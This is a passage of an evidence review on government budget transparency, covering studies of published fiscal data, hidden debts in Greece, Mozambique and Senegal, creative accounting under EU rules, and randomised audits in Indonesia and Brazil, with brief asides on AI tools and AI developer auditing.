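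It is less clear whether governments behaved differently as a result. Glennerster and Shin offer two explanations for the fall in spreads. Lenders may have charged less because they were less uncertain about a country's finances. Or publication may have imposed some discipline on governments, because a government is more likely to reduce a deficit that IMF staff call unsustainable when lenders can read the report. Only the second involves a change in government conduct, and data on borrowing costs can't easily separate the two.

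The reforms also covered much more than budgets, so de Renzio and Wehner do not count the result as evidence on fiscal disclosure. IMF staff, not the governments, wrote the annual reports. A later study, *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads* (Moretti 2012), covered 18 emerging economies over a longer period. It found that publishing the annual reports had a negligible effect, but that publishing the reports on standards reduced spreads by nearly 0.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2007.

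The biggest limitation of this evidence for judging mandates may be that governments chose whether to take part. By mid-2002, only 12 of the 23 had published an annual report. A mandate would also cover governments that preferred not to publish, and lenders might not like what those governments disclosed.

### School grants in Uganda

The most famous case for publishing budget information comes from Uganda. In the 1990s the central government sent primary schools a grant for each pupil, through district governments, to pay for books and other non-wage costs. In 1996 researchers surveyed 250 schools and compared what the schools had received with what the central government had sent. Reinikka and Svensson report in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* that the average school received only 24 percent of its grant in 1995 (other estimates range from 22 to 26 percent). More than half received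 nothing. Local officials and politicians captured most of the money.

The government responded with a campaign in the national newspapers and their local-language editions. From late 1997, they printed the central government's monthly transfers to each district so that schools and parents could ask officials where the money had gone. Researchers returned to the schools in 2002, added another 170 to the sample, and found that the average school had received 82 percent of its grant in 2001. This was a large improvement, though about 30 percent of schools still got less than two-thirds of what they were due.

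To test whether the campaign caused the rise, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools by their distance from the nearest newspaper outlet. Schools close to an outlet gained more than remote ones, as expected if the published information mattered. Head teachers at the closer schools also knew more about the grant formula and when the government released the money. Reinikka and Svensson estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in this knowledge raised the share of the grant reaching a school by a further 44 percentage points.

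Reinikka and Svensson assume that distance from a newspaper outlet affected a school's gains only through information. This is debatable, because schools near an outlet may also be closer to district offices or have better-connected parents. They compared changes over time, so permanent advantages of this sort should cancel out. But a well-connected school might also have benefited sooner from any other reform that began in the same period.

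There were several such reforms. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, lists what else happened in Uganda between the two surveys:

- The central government stopped bundling the school grant with more than twenty others into a single payment to each district, and began paying each grant into its own account.
- It abolished compulsory school fees in 1997. Enrolment almost doubled, and schools needed the grant more because they could no longer rely on parents' money.
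- It doubled the grant per pupil.
- Foreign donors made their aid conditional on proof that the money was reaching schools.
- The education ministry audited the flow of funds and commissioned reports on where it got stuck.

The share reaching schools was also rising before the campaign, from 2 percent in 1991 to 24 percent in 1995, according to Sundet (2008) in *Following the money*.

The measured advantage from newspaper access was about a quarter of the later rise in the share of grants that schools received. Hubbard reports that schools with access to a newspaper received about 9 percentage points more of their grant in 2001 than schools without. They had received slightly less in 1995, so their share rose by about 14 points more. The average rise across all schools was 58 points.

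The campaign's full effect could be larger than that. Informed head teachers may have told their colleagues, and officials who didn't know which schools had seen the figures may have decided to pay all of them. In an earlier version of their paper, Reinikka and Svensson tried to account for these effects and concluded that the campaign explained nearly 75 percent of the improvement. They left this figure out of later versions, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

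Hubbard also calculated how much money went missing. Officials diverted around 6 billion of about 8 billion Ugandan shillings in 1995, and about 7 billion of 39 billion in 2001. After adjusting for inflation, the amount diverted fell by only 12 percent. The share diverted fell much more, partly because the grant had grown. But Hubbard acknowledges that officials had access to far more money in 2001 and might have taken much more of it without the new safeguards.

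The central finding survived a replication study, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, which rebuilt the dataset from the raw survey records. Schools nearer a newspaper outlet gained more after the campaign began, but had not done so between 1991 and 1995. This result held after the study adjusted for seven signs that a community had the means or motive to fight for its grant after fees ended, such as its wealth and its closeness to a town. The effect on enrolment appeared only with a more reliable measure, and the replication did not support the original claim that pupils learned more.

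Publication probably helped more money reach Ugandan schools, although nobody knows how much of the improvement it caused. The government was already tightening its controls and donors were watching the results, which also helped.

### Attempts to repeat it

Many countries copied the Ugandan survey, but Sundet wrote in 2008 that "nowhere has the Ugandan success been replicated". A World Bank review of surveys in eight countries had claimed a direct effect on the flow of money only in Uganda.

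Sundet reports that in 2004 a Tanzanian research organisation surveyed 210 schools and found that about 40 percent of the money in a popular education programme was leaking away. The finance ministry disputed the method. The researchers answered its objections in their final draft, but the government never formally responded. Sundet suspects that ministers did not want to confront powerful interests before the following year's election.

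Tanzania had been publishing its transfers to districts since about 2002, following Uganda's example, but independent researchers found the figures too aggregated to help anyone monitor local officials. In Uganda, a head teacher who knew the formula could work out how much the school was owed and notice if the money didn't arrive. Tanzanian head teachers often didn't know what their schools were entitled to and couldn't work it out from the published totals.

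Francken, Minten and Swinnen reported in 2009 that access to information about the end of school fees in Madagascar reduced the diversion of education money. But Haus and colleagues were surprised in 2022 by how little published research had followed the Ugandan work, given that practitioners still widely use the kind of survey it used.

### Local evidence for national laws

In their 2022 review, Haus and colleagues point out that most of the convincing studies are about villages, schools or municipalities, while donors and campaigners put much of their effort into national budgets. They say it is often unclear whether findings about participation in local decisions carry over to national policy.

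A practical reason for the gap is that researchers can compare hundreds of municipalities that differ in what they published and when, but a country has only one national budget. In Uganda, where the campaign was national, Reinikka and Svensson could estimate its effect only because some schools were more exposed to it than others.

Local results may not carry over for another reason. A school grant is a fixed sum that a particular group of people expects. When it goes missing, they have a strong reason to complain and a good idea of whom to blame. Few people have as much at stake personally in whether the finance ministry has recorded a pension liability correctly.

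To study national reforms, Haus and colleagues suggest introducing a disclosure rule in some ministries before others and comparing them in the meantime, or looking at individual transactions instead of national totals. Bauhr and colleagues took the second approach with more than 3.5 million government contracts from 30 European countries. Where public bodies disclosed more, especially when they invited bids, they awarded fewer single-bid contracts, which are a warning sign of corruption. The study's design was not strong enough for Haus and colleagues to include it among the twelve studies they consider convincing on cause and effect. Neither approach would work well for a law that requires a single finance ministry to publish its overall deficit from a fixed date.

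## How complete and truthful are the budgets governments publish?

Governments publish more about their budgets than they did twenty years ago, but most still fall well short of the standard campaigners set. The average country scored 45 out of 100 for transparency in the 2025 Open Budget Survey, and the survey's minimum for informed public debate is 61. Even a good score doesn't mean the figures are true. Some governments have published budgets for years while keeping large debts out of them.

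### How the Open Budget Survey scores a country

The survey checks for eight documents that a government should publish over a budget year, from an early statement of its plans, through the budget itself and progress reports, to a year-end report and an audit. The International Budget Partnership's *Tajikistan* page says that an independent budget expert in each country fills in the questionnaire, which has 109 equally weighted indicators of transparency. The indicators cover whether each document is online, whether it came out on time and how much information it contains.

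The International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2019 Methodology* (2020) requires the expert answering the survey to support every answer with evidence, such as a citation from a budget document. On most questions, the best answer earns 100 points, the next two earn 67 and 33, and the worst earns 0. The country's score is the average. Governments may comment on the draft, and 100 of the 125 governments in the 2023 edition did so (International Budget Partnership, 2024).

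This makes the score hard to dispute, since anyone can check whether a document is on a website. But the indicators are weighted equally, so each is worth at most 100 ÷ 109, or about 0.9 points. If only one indicator covers a topic, a government can leave that topic out and lose less than a point, whether the topic is trivial or involves a risk that could bankrupt the state.

Tajikistan's score rose from 16 in 2021 to 47 in 2025, partly because the government put its mid-year review online and added information to its budget proposal. But it did not produce a year-end report for 2023, which should describe the state of the accounts after the money is spent. People can now learn much more about what the government plans to do than about how the year turned out.

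Budget transparency is slowly improving worldwide. The IMF's *Making Budgets Work in a Turbulent Time* (2024) described "slow, incremental improvements" over several years. The 2023 Open Budget Survey found a one-point rise from the previous round, according to Transparency International Armenia's *Open Budget Survey finds countries are not transparent enough on debt*. The Open Government Partnership's *Opening Public Budgets* reports that scores rose by 14 percent between 2010 and 2025 in its member countries, whose governments have promised to become more open. Those governments chose to join, so they may have improved faster than others. The survey's headline averages are also hard to compare between editions because the number of countries covered fell from 125 in 2023 to 82 in 2025.

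### Are the figures true?

The survey's researchers record what a budget document contains, but they can't check it against the finance ministry's ledgers. A government that publishes a full table of its debts gets credit even if the table understates them by a billion dollars. The survey also gives credit for publishing an audit report and scores oversight separately, but these are only indirect signs that the numbers are reliable.

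The IMF's Fiscal Transparency Code comes somewhat closer to testing whether budgets are truthful. De Renzio and Wehner describe the 2014 version as benchmarks for fiscal reporting, forecasting and budgeting, and managing fiscal risks. The Code calls for independent audits, explanations when a government revises old figures, and tables that reconcile a government's borrowing with the change in its debt. IMF staff who evaluate a country against it can also talk to officials and see internal records. However, they evaluate a country only when its government asks, while the Open Budget Survey can score a government that doesn't want to be scored. IMF staff also review reporting practices rather than trace every payment, so officials who want to conceal a loan can conceal it from them too.

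So both measures mainly capture what Heald calls nominal transparency. They are good at detecting governments that publish little but much worse at detecting strategic opacity.

### Debt that the deficit doesn't explain

Outsiders can sometimes detect this with arithmetic. A government that spends more than it collects has to borrow the difference, so its debt should grow by about as much as its deficit. Economists call whatever is left over the stock-flow adjustment:

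stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit

Suppose a government reports a deficit of 5 in a year when its debt rises from 100 to 108. The debt grew by 8, so the adjustment is 8 − 5 = 3, the amount that something other than the reported deficit added to the debt.

The explanation may be innocent. The government might have borrowed 2 to lend to students, which doesn't count towards the deficit because the students have to repay it. If it also has debts in dollars and its own currency fell, those debts could have grown by 1 in local money without any new borrowing.

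The other possibility is creative accounting, recording transactions so that the reported deficit or debt is smaller than the real one. Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014), in *It Isn't Just about Greece*, give an example from Portugal. The government regularly covered the losses of state-owned companies, including the Lisbon metro. Such payments are subsidies and should add to the deficit, but the government recorded them as share purchases, as if it had received something of equal value in return. It still had to borrow the money, so its debt rose while its reported deficit did not. In 2002 Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, challenged the government, which had refused to provide information on about €7.4 billion of subsidies to seven companies.

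Recording purchases late has a similar effect. EU accounting rules require a government to record a purchase when the goods arrive. If it pays for a delivery but leaves it out of the accounts, its reported deficit is too low, but its reported debt is not. A 2004 Eurostat audit found that Greece had under-recorded military spending in this way for several years.

Some accounting tricks leave no gap between the deficit and the change in debt. Seiferling (2013), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments, Government's Integrated Balance Sheet and Fiscal Transparency*, lists several devices from the literature, such as selling a public building and renting it back. The sale brings in cash, so the government reports a smaller deficit and borrows less that year, and the two figures match even though it will pay rent for decades. A government can also move a payday from the last day of one financial year to the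 first day of the next. If it keeps its accounts on a cash basis, the deficit and borrowing both fall in the earlier year, and the stock-flow adjustment, which measures the gap, is zero.

### When governments resort to creative accounting

Alt and colleagues looked for patterns in the stock-flow adjustments of 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007. If the adjustments were all legitimate, they should have had little relation to elections.

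The EU's Stability and Growth Pact, which took effect in 1998, limited annual deficits to 3 percent of GDP and debt to 60 percent. A government about to exceed the deficit limit could cut spending or raise taxes, which might anger voters, or it could exceed the limit openly and risk a penalty. It could also make the deficit look smaller without changing its policies. This avoids both voter anger and a penalty as long as nobody notices, but the debt continues to grow.

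Governments behaved differently depending on how transparent their budgets were. The transparency score reflected, among other things, whether the budget analysed fiscal risks and whether independent auditors checked the annual accounts. In a country as opaque as Greece, the least transparent of the 14, each year closer to an election added about 1 percent of GDP to the adjustment. At the transparency level of Italy and Portugal, it added about 0.5 percent, which in 2002 was worth roughly €6.9 billion in Italy and €750 million in Portugal. The electoral pattern disappeared among the most transparent countries. Economic slumps were also associated with larger adjustments, but only where transparency was low.

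The pact itself seems to have made things worse in the most opaque countries. At Greece's level of transparency, the adjustment was about 4 percent of GDP higher once the limits applied, or €6.6 billion for Greece in 2002. The limits had no significant effect on the adjustment in more transparent countries. A limit on a reported number gives a government a reason to change that number, and the easiest way may be to change the report, though transparency makes this riskier.

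For six of the countries, Alt and colleagues could break down the adjustment. Purchases of shares stood out, followed by late recording of deliveries. At Portugal's level of transparency, these two items together grew by about 0.6 percent of GDP with each year closer to an election, which is a fifth of the deficit the pact allowed. The timing of governments' share purchases, such as those in their own railways, is probably not a coincidence.

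The pattern is persuasive, but the study has only one transparency score per country, so it can't show whether the gimmicks stop when a country becomes more transparent. Alt and Lassen's work on election-year deficits has the same limitation. However, Eurostat had already corrected some of the data, so the true amounts were probably larger.

Broader evidence points the same way. Weber (2012), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Transparency*, examined adjustments in 163 countries and found that valuation changes and similar innocent causes explained only part of them. Some countries had persistently larger adjustments than others, and these tended to be the less transparent ones. (Transparency scores are available for fewer countries, and de Renzio and Wehner give the sample for that comparison as 87.)

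Seiferling disputes this reading. The usual calculation compares the deficit with gross debt, which ignores anything the government owns. A government that borrows to build up a savings fund will therefore have a large adjustment every year even if it hides nothing. Some of the adjustments in Weber's data were bigger than a country's annual output, which is hard to attribute to accounting tricks. Seiferling took 22 countries that report a full financial balance sheet and subtracted every recorded purchase of financial assets and every change in value. This removed most of the discrepancy, and what remained had no correlation with transparency.

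This is a good reason not to treat a large adjustment as proof of dishonesty, but it is weaker evidence that creative accounting is rare. If Portugal records a subsidy to its metro as a purchase of shares, the full balance sheet will show the purchase, and the money will count as explained under Seiferling's method even though it was a subsidy. To discover that, someone has to check whether the shares are worth anything, which requires access to the company's books and the authority to overrule the government's answer. Seiferling's 22 countries also had to publish unusually complete accounts to be included, so they probably include few of the governments with the most to hide.

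### Loans that never reached the accounts

The arithmetic cannot reveal hidden debt when a government leaves out both the loan and the spending. Suppose the government in the earlier example also borrows 10 in secret and spends it off the books. It still reports debt of 108 and a deficit of 5, so the adjustment is still 3, and a reader could not tell from the published figures that the real debt is 118.

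Greece, Mozambique and Senegal all understated their debts or spending, and each understatement was exposed by someone with access that ordinary readers of the budget lacked.

In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 percent of GDP, when its predecessor had forecast 3.7 percent. The new government also raised the 2008 figure from 5 percent to 7.7 percent, and Eurostat later put the 2009 deficit above 15 percent. Part of the gap came from the recession and from overspending before the election, but earlier accounts had also left out unpaid hospital bills and the losses of some state-owned companies. Lenders demanded far higher interest, and in May 2010 Greece needed a rescue of €110 billion from other euro countries and the IMF.

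The Greek deficit figures could stay wrong for so long because the national statistics office was part of the finance ministry, so the officials who compiled them worked for the minister whom a large deficit would embarrass. Eurostat had questioned Greek data for years, but it depended on what the Greek authorities sent. After the crisis Greece made its statistics office independent, and the EU gave Eurostat stronger powers to inspect national records.

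In Mozambique, three state-owned companies borrowed about $2 billion in 2013 and 2014, supposedly for a tuna fishing fleet and coastal security. The finance minister, Manuel Chang, guaranteed the loans, so the state would have to repay them if the companies could not. One loan was public, but the government hid the rest, worth more than $1 billion, from parliament and the IMF. It admitted to the hidden loans after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on one of them in April 2016. The IMF and foreign donors suspended their support, and Mozambique defaulted on its debt the following year. In 2024 a jury in New York convicted Chang of conspiring to commit fraud and money laundering.

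A guarantee is easy to hide because no money leaves the treasury when a minister signs it, so the annual budget has no payment for an auditor or a member of parliament to ask about. Borrowing through companies also helped hide the loans, since their debts fell outside the central government's accounts. The lenders knew about the loans but had no duty to tell Mozambique's citizens.

A more recent case is Senegal, where President Bassirou Diomaye Faye took office in April 2024 and ordered an audit of the public finances. According to Afronomicslaw's *Sovereign Debt News Update No. 140*, Reuters reported in September 2024 that the audit had found larger deficits and debts than the previous government had disclosed, and Senegal's Court of Audit confirmed the higher debt figures in February 2025. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hidden Billions* notes that the country already had a code of transparency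 for its public finances.

The International Budget Partnership's *Senegal* page for 2021 gave the country a score of 40 out of 100, before it emerged that its debt figures had been wrong for years. The discovery hardly affected the score, which was 42 by 2025, according to the International Budget Partnership, against an average of 38 in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither score was high enough to be read as an endorsement of Senegal's accounts, but a lender who compared the country with its neighbours would have thought it slightly more open than most.

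The Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability programme (PEFA), which grades governments' financial management from A to D, gave a clearer warning. Financial Afrik's *What the PEFA scores had predicted* reports that Senegal scored above the regional average on preparing budgets and forecasts but got D and D+ on the indicators most relevant to hidden debt. An average across all the indicators would have obscured these low grades. Lenders kept lending even though the weakness was on record before the scandal.

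Researchers can now date Senegal's missing loans by comparing successive editions of the World Bank's annual international debt statistics. If the latest edition includes a loan from 2021 that the previous one lacked, somebody failed to report it at the time. Finance for Development Lab's *What we learn from the new International Debt Statistics* used this method to work out when Senegal took on the missing debt and which lenders were involved. Comparing versions takes little effort, and it works on any document that an organisation updates, including an AI developer's safety framework. But it could not have exposed the concealment in Senegal, because the missing loans appeared in the statistics only after the audit had forced a correction.

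In both Greece and Senegal, the correction began with a new government, which could blame its predecessor. A change of government is not a reliable check, because a party that stays in power lacks this motive. The known cases may therefore underrepresent countries where power rarely changes hands. A new government may also be tempted to exaggerate the problems it inherited, which is one reason the confirmation by Senegal's Court of Audit matters.

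The International Budget Partnership has begun to look at debt separately. *Towards Closing the Debt Accountability Gap*, its report on a pilot in 11 countries including Senegal, explains that borrowing often escapes the scrutiny that other parts of the budget receive. Legislatures may do little more than approve decisions the government has already made, and some audit offices have limited access to borrowing records.

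### Moving spending to where fewer people look

Officials can also reduce what outsiders see without falsifying anything, by moving an activity from a closely watched category to one where the rules require less disclosure.

Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found in *Distortion by Audit* (2024) that Chilean public agencies ran fewer auctions and signed more direct contracts after an audit. Agencies advertise auctions openly to suppliers, while in a direct contract they buy from a supplier they choose. The national audit office used a scoring rule to help decide which agencies to audit, so the researchers could compare agencies just above a cutoff with very similar agencies just below it.

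This looks perverse, because audits often reduce corruption. But the auditors checked whether officials followed the steps required by law, and the law requires many more steps for an auction than for a direct contract, so an auction gives officials more chances to make a mistake. To use invented numbers, if an auditor checks 30 steps in an auction and 10 in a direct contract, and an honest official has a 2 percent chance of a mistake at each step, the auditor will find at least one mistake in about 45 percent of auctions but only 18 percent of direct contracts. Even an honest official who wants a clean audit report will therefore learn to avoid auctions.

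The Chilean agencies could do this because the law let them choose between procedures and the auditors counted breaches without adjusting for the number of rules in each procedure. The same could happen under any disclosure rule that requires more from one category of activity than from its close substitute. Unless lawmakers also watch the less visible category, they may see a shrinking share of what goes on.

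Open-data portals can have similar gaps. In *Openwashing by Architecture*, Peixoto (2026) describes building an AI tool to answer questions about public spending in an unnamed middle-income Latin American country. The government offers its budget data through an interface that software can query, with line items for hundreds of public bodies going back more than a decade. When Peixoto asked about one oversight institution, the tool quickly produced neat charts, but the data included only about a fifth of the institution's actual budget for the latest year. Peixoto established the actual figure from parliamentary testimony, press reports and the institution's own audit documents.

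The data had no notice saying it was incomplete. A separate finance ministry website had fuller figures, but only as interactive charts, so users would have to click through filters and copy the numbers by hand. Anyone who used the more convenient source would get a wrong answer that looked authoritative. Peixoto therefore argues that publishing part of the data can be worse than publishing none, because when a dataset is missing, people at least know that they don't have the answer.

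This is one institution in one anonymous country, so the claim is hard to check and gives little evidence of how common the problem is. Peixoto doesn't claim to know whether the omission was intentional. The explanation of how it could last applies more widely. No rule required the public data to match the government's internal records, nobody audited how much the data covered, and there was no penalty for leaving things out. Few people had the skills to query the data, so the government was unlikely to hear complaints.

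AI tools make such queries much easier, which could spread the wrong figure faster or lead more people to notice it. Peixoto recommends that portals state what fraction of the underlying records they include and which kinds of spending they leave out, and that auditors be able to check the published data against the government's own systems. Stating coverage would take little work, and it would replace an unstated omission with a specific claim that someone could prove false.

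## Do outside audits work better than self-reported figures?

As far as anyone has measured, outside audits work better than self-reported figures. Studies in several countries have found that officials steal less when they expect an outside audit, and that voters punish mayors whose audits reveal corruption.

Almost all of these studies test the combined effect of having an independent body audit the accounts and telling the public what it found. They do not show that anything improves when a government publishes its own accounts and nobody checks them. One suggests that a lot of theft can still occur under self-reporting.

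### Digging up roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan.

Every village already had to disclose its spending. The team building the road received the money in three instalments. To get the second and third, it had to report to an open village meeting on how it had used the funds so far, and the meeting had to approve the report. Only 30 to 50 people came, out of about 2,500 adults, and most of them belonged to the village elite.

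Olken needed an independent estimate of each road's cost to check the reports. After construction ended, engineers dug ten holes at random points in each road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand and gravel is always lost during construction, so the researchers also built four short test roads, where they knew nothing had been stolen, to measure the normal loss. After allowing for this loss, Olken counted the gap between the reported and estimated costs as missing.

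In villages that had not been promised an audit, about 28 percent of the reported spending on roads was missing, even though the teams had accounted for all of it in public. The teams reported accurate prices on average but exaggerated the quantities. This makes sense because prices are easier to check. Anyone can ask what a truckload of gravel costs, but it is hard to tell how much gravel is in a road without digging it up.

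Olken randomly assigned almost half of the villages to an audit. Before construction began, these villages learned that the government's audit agency was certain to examine their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. The auditors would inspect the books and the road, then read out their findings at a village meeting. In these villages, about 19 percent of the spending was missing. Across several analyses, Olken estimates that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, although one analysis of the roads alone gave less than five.

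The teams seem to have put more material and paid labour into the roads, not just written more careful reports, but this finding is less certain. The threat of an audit probably mattered more than the audit itself, because Olken's engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited once did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

Even when an audit was certain, 19 percent of spending was still missing, partly because the audits rarely produced proof of theft. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure that only looked suspicious, such as missing receipts or bids that suppliers had made orally instead of in writing. Indonesian prosecutors also seldom charged village officials. The auditors weren't simply corrupt, since they gave worse scores for record-keeping to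 villages where the engineers found more money missing. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and missing spending in those villages fell to about 6 percent.

The auditors did not check who got the paid jobs, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get one in audited villages than elsewhere. Olken suspects that jobs for relatives partly replaced theft, much as Chilean agencies moved from auctions to direct contracts after an audit. But a project head worried about an audit might also have hired relatives because they were more reliable workers.

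### Could a better audience replace the auditor?

Olken also tested a cheaper remedy, bringing more people to the meetings where the teams presented their own accounts. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head normally sends the invitations, so the head can fill the room with supporters. In a third of the villages, the researchers had 300 or 500 extra invitations distributed before each meeting. In another third, they added an anonymous comment form and read a summary of the replies aloud.

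The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Across all the villages, attendees discussed a problem that might involve corruption at only 7 percent of meetings, and they took serious action, such as replacing a supplier or asking for money back, at only 3 percent.

The invitations reduced wage theft, perhaps because workers came to demand money they were personally owed. The invitations had no effect on missing materials, which were a much larger part of the cost. A thin layer of gravel harms everyone in the village a little, so each person can leave the complaining to someone else.

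On these figures, auditors did far better than villagers. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and found a striking difference that the average didn't show. Olken had assigned the audits and the invitations independently, so some villages had both, some had one and some had neither. The table gives the average missing share of spending in each group. It combines villages that received invitations with and without comment forms, and includes only invitations sent home with schoolchildren.

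| | No promised audit | Promised audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

The invitations reduced missing spending by about as much as an audit did where no audit was planned, but made no difference where one was. After adjusting for differences between subdistricts, Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that invitations without an audit reduced missing spending by 8.3 percentage points. They also estimate that inviting villagers was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing, and they found no sign that the invitations led officials to hire more relatives.

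Their explanation is that people see less point in speaking up when they expect a professional to do the checking. The invitations led people to raise more problems and made serious action more likely only in villages without a promised audit. Attendance followed the same pattern, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

I would not put too much weight on this.

 

The result holds only for invitations that went through schools. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the invitations did little, probably because many went to supporters of the village leadership. Splitting one experiment into ever smaller groups after the fact also makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

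Still, this is the closest that research on audits comes to supporting self-reported figures, since the villagers were responding to the team's own account. But few readers of a national budget have the advantages these villagers had. They lived beside the road, some had worked on it, and the team needed the meeting's approval to get its next instalment.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors visits for a week or two to examine the accounts, inspect building work and check that public services exist. The federal audit office then posts its findings online and sends them to prosecutors and the local legislature. Because the municipalities are chosen at random, researchers can treat the programme almost as an experiment.

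Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 mayors who were eligible for re-election in October 2004. Auditors, assigned by lottery, went to 205 of their municipalities before the election and to 168 afterwards. Because the auditors eventually reported on both groups, Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors with equally bad records, some audited before the election and others after it.

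On average, an audit before the election made no clear difference to a mayor's chance of re-election, but large gains and losses can cancel out in an average. When auditors reported two corrupt violations, such as rigged contracts or inflated invoices, the mayor's chance of re-election fell by 7 percentage points. With three violations, it fell by almost 14.

Local radio made these effects larger. In municipalities with one station, a report of two violations reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a report that found no corruption raised it by 17. Challengers also spread the news. In the small city of Viçosa, one showed the audit report on a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

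The lottery did not determine which places had radio stations, so stations might be more common where voters pay more attention to politics. Ferraz and Finan found similar results after allowing for differences in education, urbanisation and political competition, which makes that explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

Voters clearly used the audits, and auditors also found about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities having a repeat audit with others that the same lottery had picked for the first time. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal transfers, and about 30 percent of audited money was diverted, so the reduction was worth roughly 355,000 reais a year per municipality. This reduction is useful, but most of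 the corruption remained. Earlier audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored medical supplies.

Avis and colleagues found no sign that mayors had learned to hide corruption better instead of reducing it. Municipalities with an earlier audit had not switched to different types of corruption or moved spending to sectors where corruption was less common. But these checks can't detect corruption that the auditors missed.

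*Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) tested the threat of an audit more directly. In May 2009 the audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This temporarily raised their annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption by about 15. So a government may not need to audit everyone to change how officials behave.

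The threat did not make patients more satisfied with local health services, or make officials follow the eligibility rules for a cash benefit more closely. According to Haus and colleagues, Zamboni and Litschig attribute the uneven results to differences in how likely and severe the penalties were. Officials presumably have more to fear from rigging a contract than from running a mediocre clinic.

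Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that senior municipal bureaucrats in Brazil tended to keep their jobs after auditors uncovered corruption, even though the law allows severe penalties. In the short run, they found improvements only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

### Timing, reach and independence

Officials can prepare for an audit if they know when it is coming, as mayors in Puerto Rico do. Haus and colleagues report that Bobonis and colleagues found less corruption there when a damaging audit could come out before an election, but that the improvement did not last. Voters still rewarded it, since the mayors who had restrained themselves were more likely to win re-election. Brazilian mayors have less opportunity to prepare because they don't know when the audit lottery will pick them.

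Voters also need the findings at the right time. When a ward councillor in South Africa dies, the municipality holds a by-election, so the date has nothing to do with the audit calendar. Berliner and Wehner found that the party of the mayor gained about 5 percentage points after an improved audit and lost about 5 after a poor one. But this happened only when the by-election came shortly after the national release of the audit results. (Wehner is also a co-author of the review that describes this study.)

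In Mexico, Larreguy and colleagues found that the effect of an audit depended on local broadcasters, as in Brazil. Where auditors found substantial unauthorised or badly targeted spending, each additional station reduced the vote share of the mayor's party by about 1 percentage point. Where the audit was favourable, each additional station increased the party's vote share. Local media made no such difference in South Africa, perhaps because the national release attracted enough coverage on its own.

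The way a municipality gets its auditor matters too. Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their accounts, until a reform required auditors to be drawn at random. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so Vannutelli could compare those that switched earlier with those that switched later. After the switch, the average municipality's net surplus rose by about 1 percent of its annual budget. This suggests that auditors are stricter when they don't owe their job to the person they are checking, though a larger surplus isn't always good and the study did not measure corruption. Illinois's new law lets AI developers choose their own auditors, which is closer to the system Italy abandoned.

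### Fear of the law, fear of voters or publicity?

An official who expects an audit may fear prosecution, losing the next election, or public embarrassment. Studies often don't separate these fears because the same audit report can lead to all three outcomes.

The best attempt to separate fear of voters from fear of legal punishment comes from Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row. Second-term mayors can't run for re-election, so if fear of voters were the main reason corruption fell, audits should have had much more effect on first-term mayors. Avis and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect on first- and second-term mayors. Using a statistical model, they attribute 72 percent of the fall in corruption to what they call legal discipline. Mayors had good reason to fear legal punishment, since an earlier audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a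 mayor's conviction for corruption by about 20 percent.

The 72 percent figure is less precise than it looks. The comparisons between groups of mayors have wide margins of error, and "legal discipline" in the model covers any harm to a mayor other than losing an election, including damage to reputation. The study is therefore stronger evidence against elections as the main reason than for the law as the main reason.

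Elections seem to have mattered more in Java, where prosecutions were rare and audits worked best when the village head would soon face the voters. The evidence suggests that legal penalties mattered most in Brazil. The simplest explanation for both results is that officials respond to whichever punishment they have real reason to fear.

There is much less evidence that embarrassment alone changes conduct. None of these studies compares published audits with confidential ones. A government could make that comparison by sending every audit to prosecutors but publishing only a random selection. Haus and colleagues similarly note that, in the Brazilian experiment with audit risk, it is unclear how much of the effect came from publication and how much from fear of detection and legal penalties.

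Publicity seems to make the other two threats more effective by telling voters what the auditors found and warning other officials. Avis and colleagues found that each additional neighbouring municipality with an audit reduced corruption by 7.5 percent in places with a local AM radio station and by 10.4 percent in those with local television. They found no such effect in places without local media. In one case they describe, the radio announced that police had arrested a mayor after an audit, and a blog reported that the mayor of a neighbouring municipality then left in a small plane, afraid of being next.

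## Who uses published budgets, and what do they need to succeed?

The people who use published government budgets are mostly campaigners, researchers and journalists, and their documented successes tend to involve an ally with some power over the spender. Large randomised trials have found that giving ordinary people information about their politicians or clinics usually changes little, even when somebody helps them organise.

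### Why so few people read budgets

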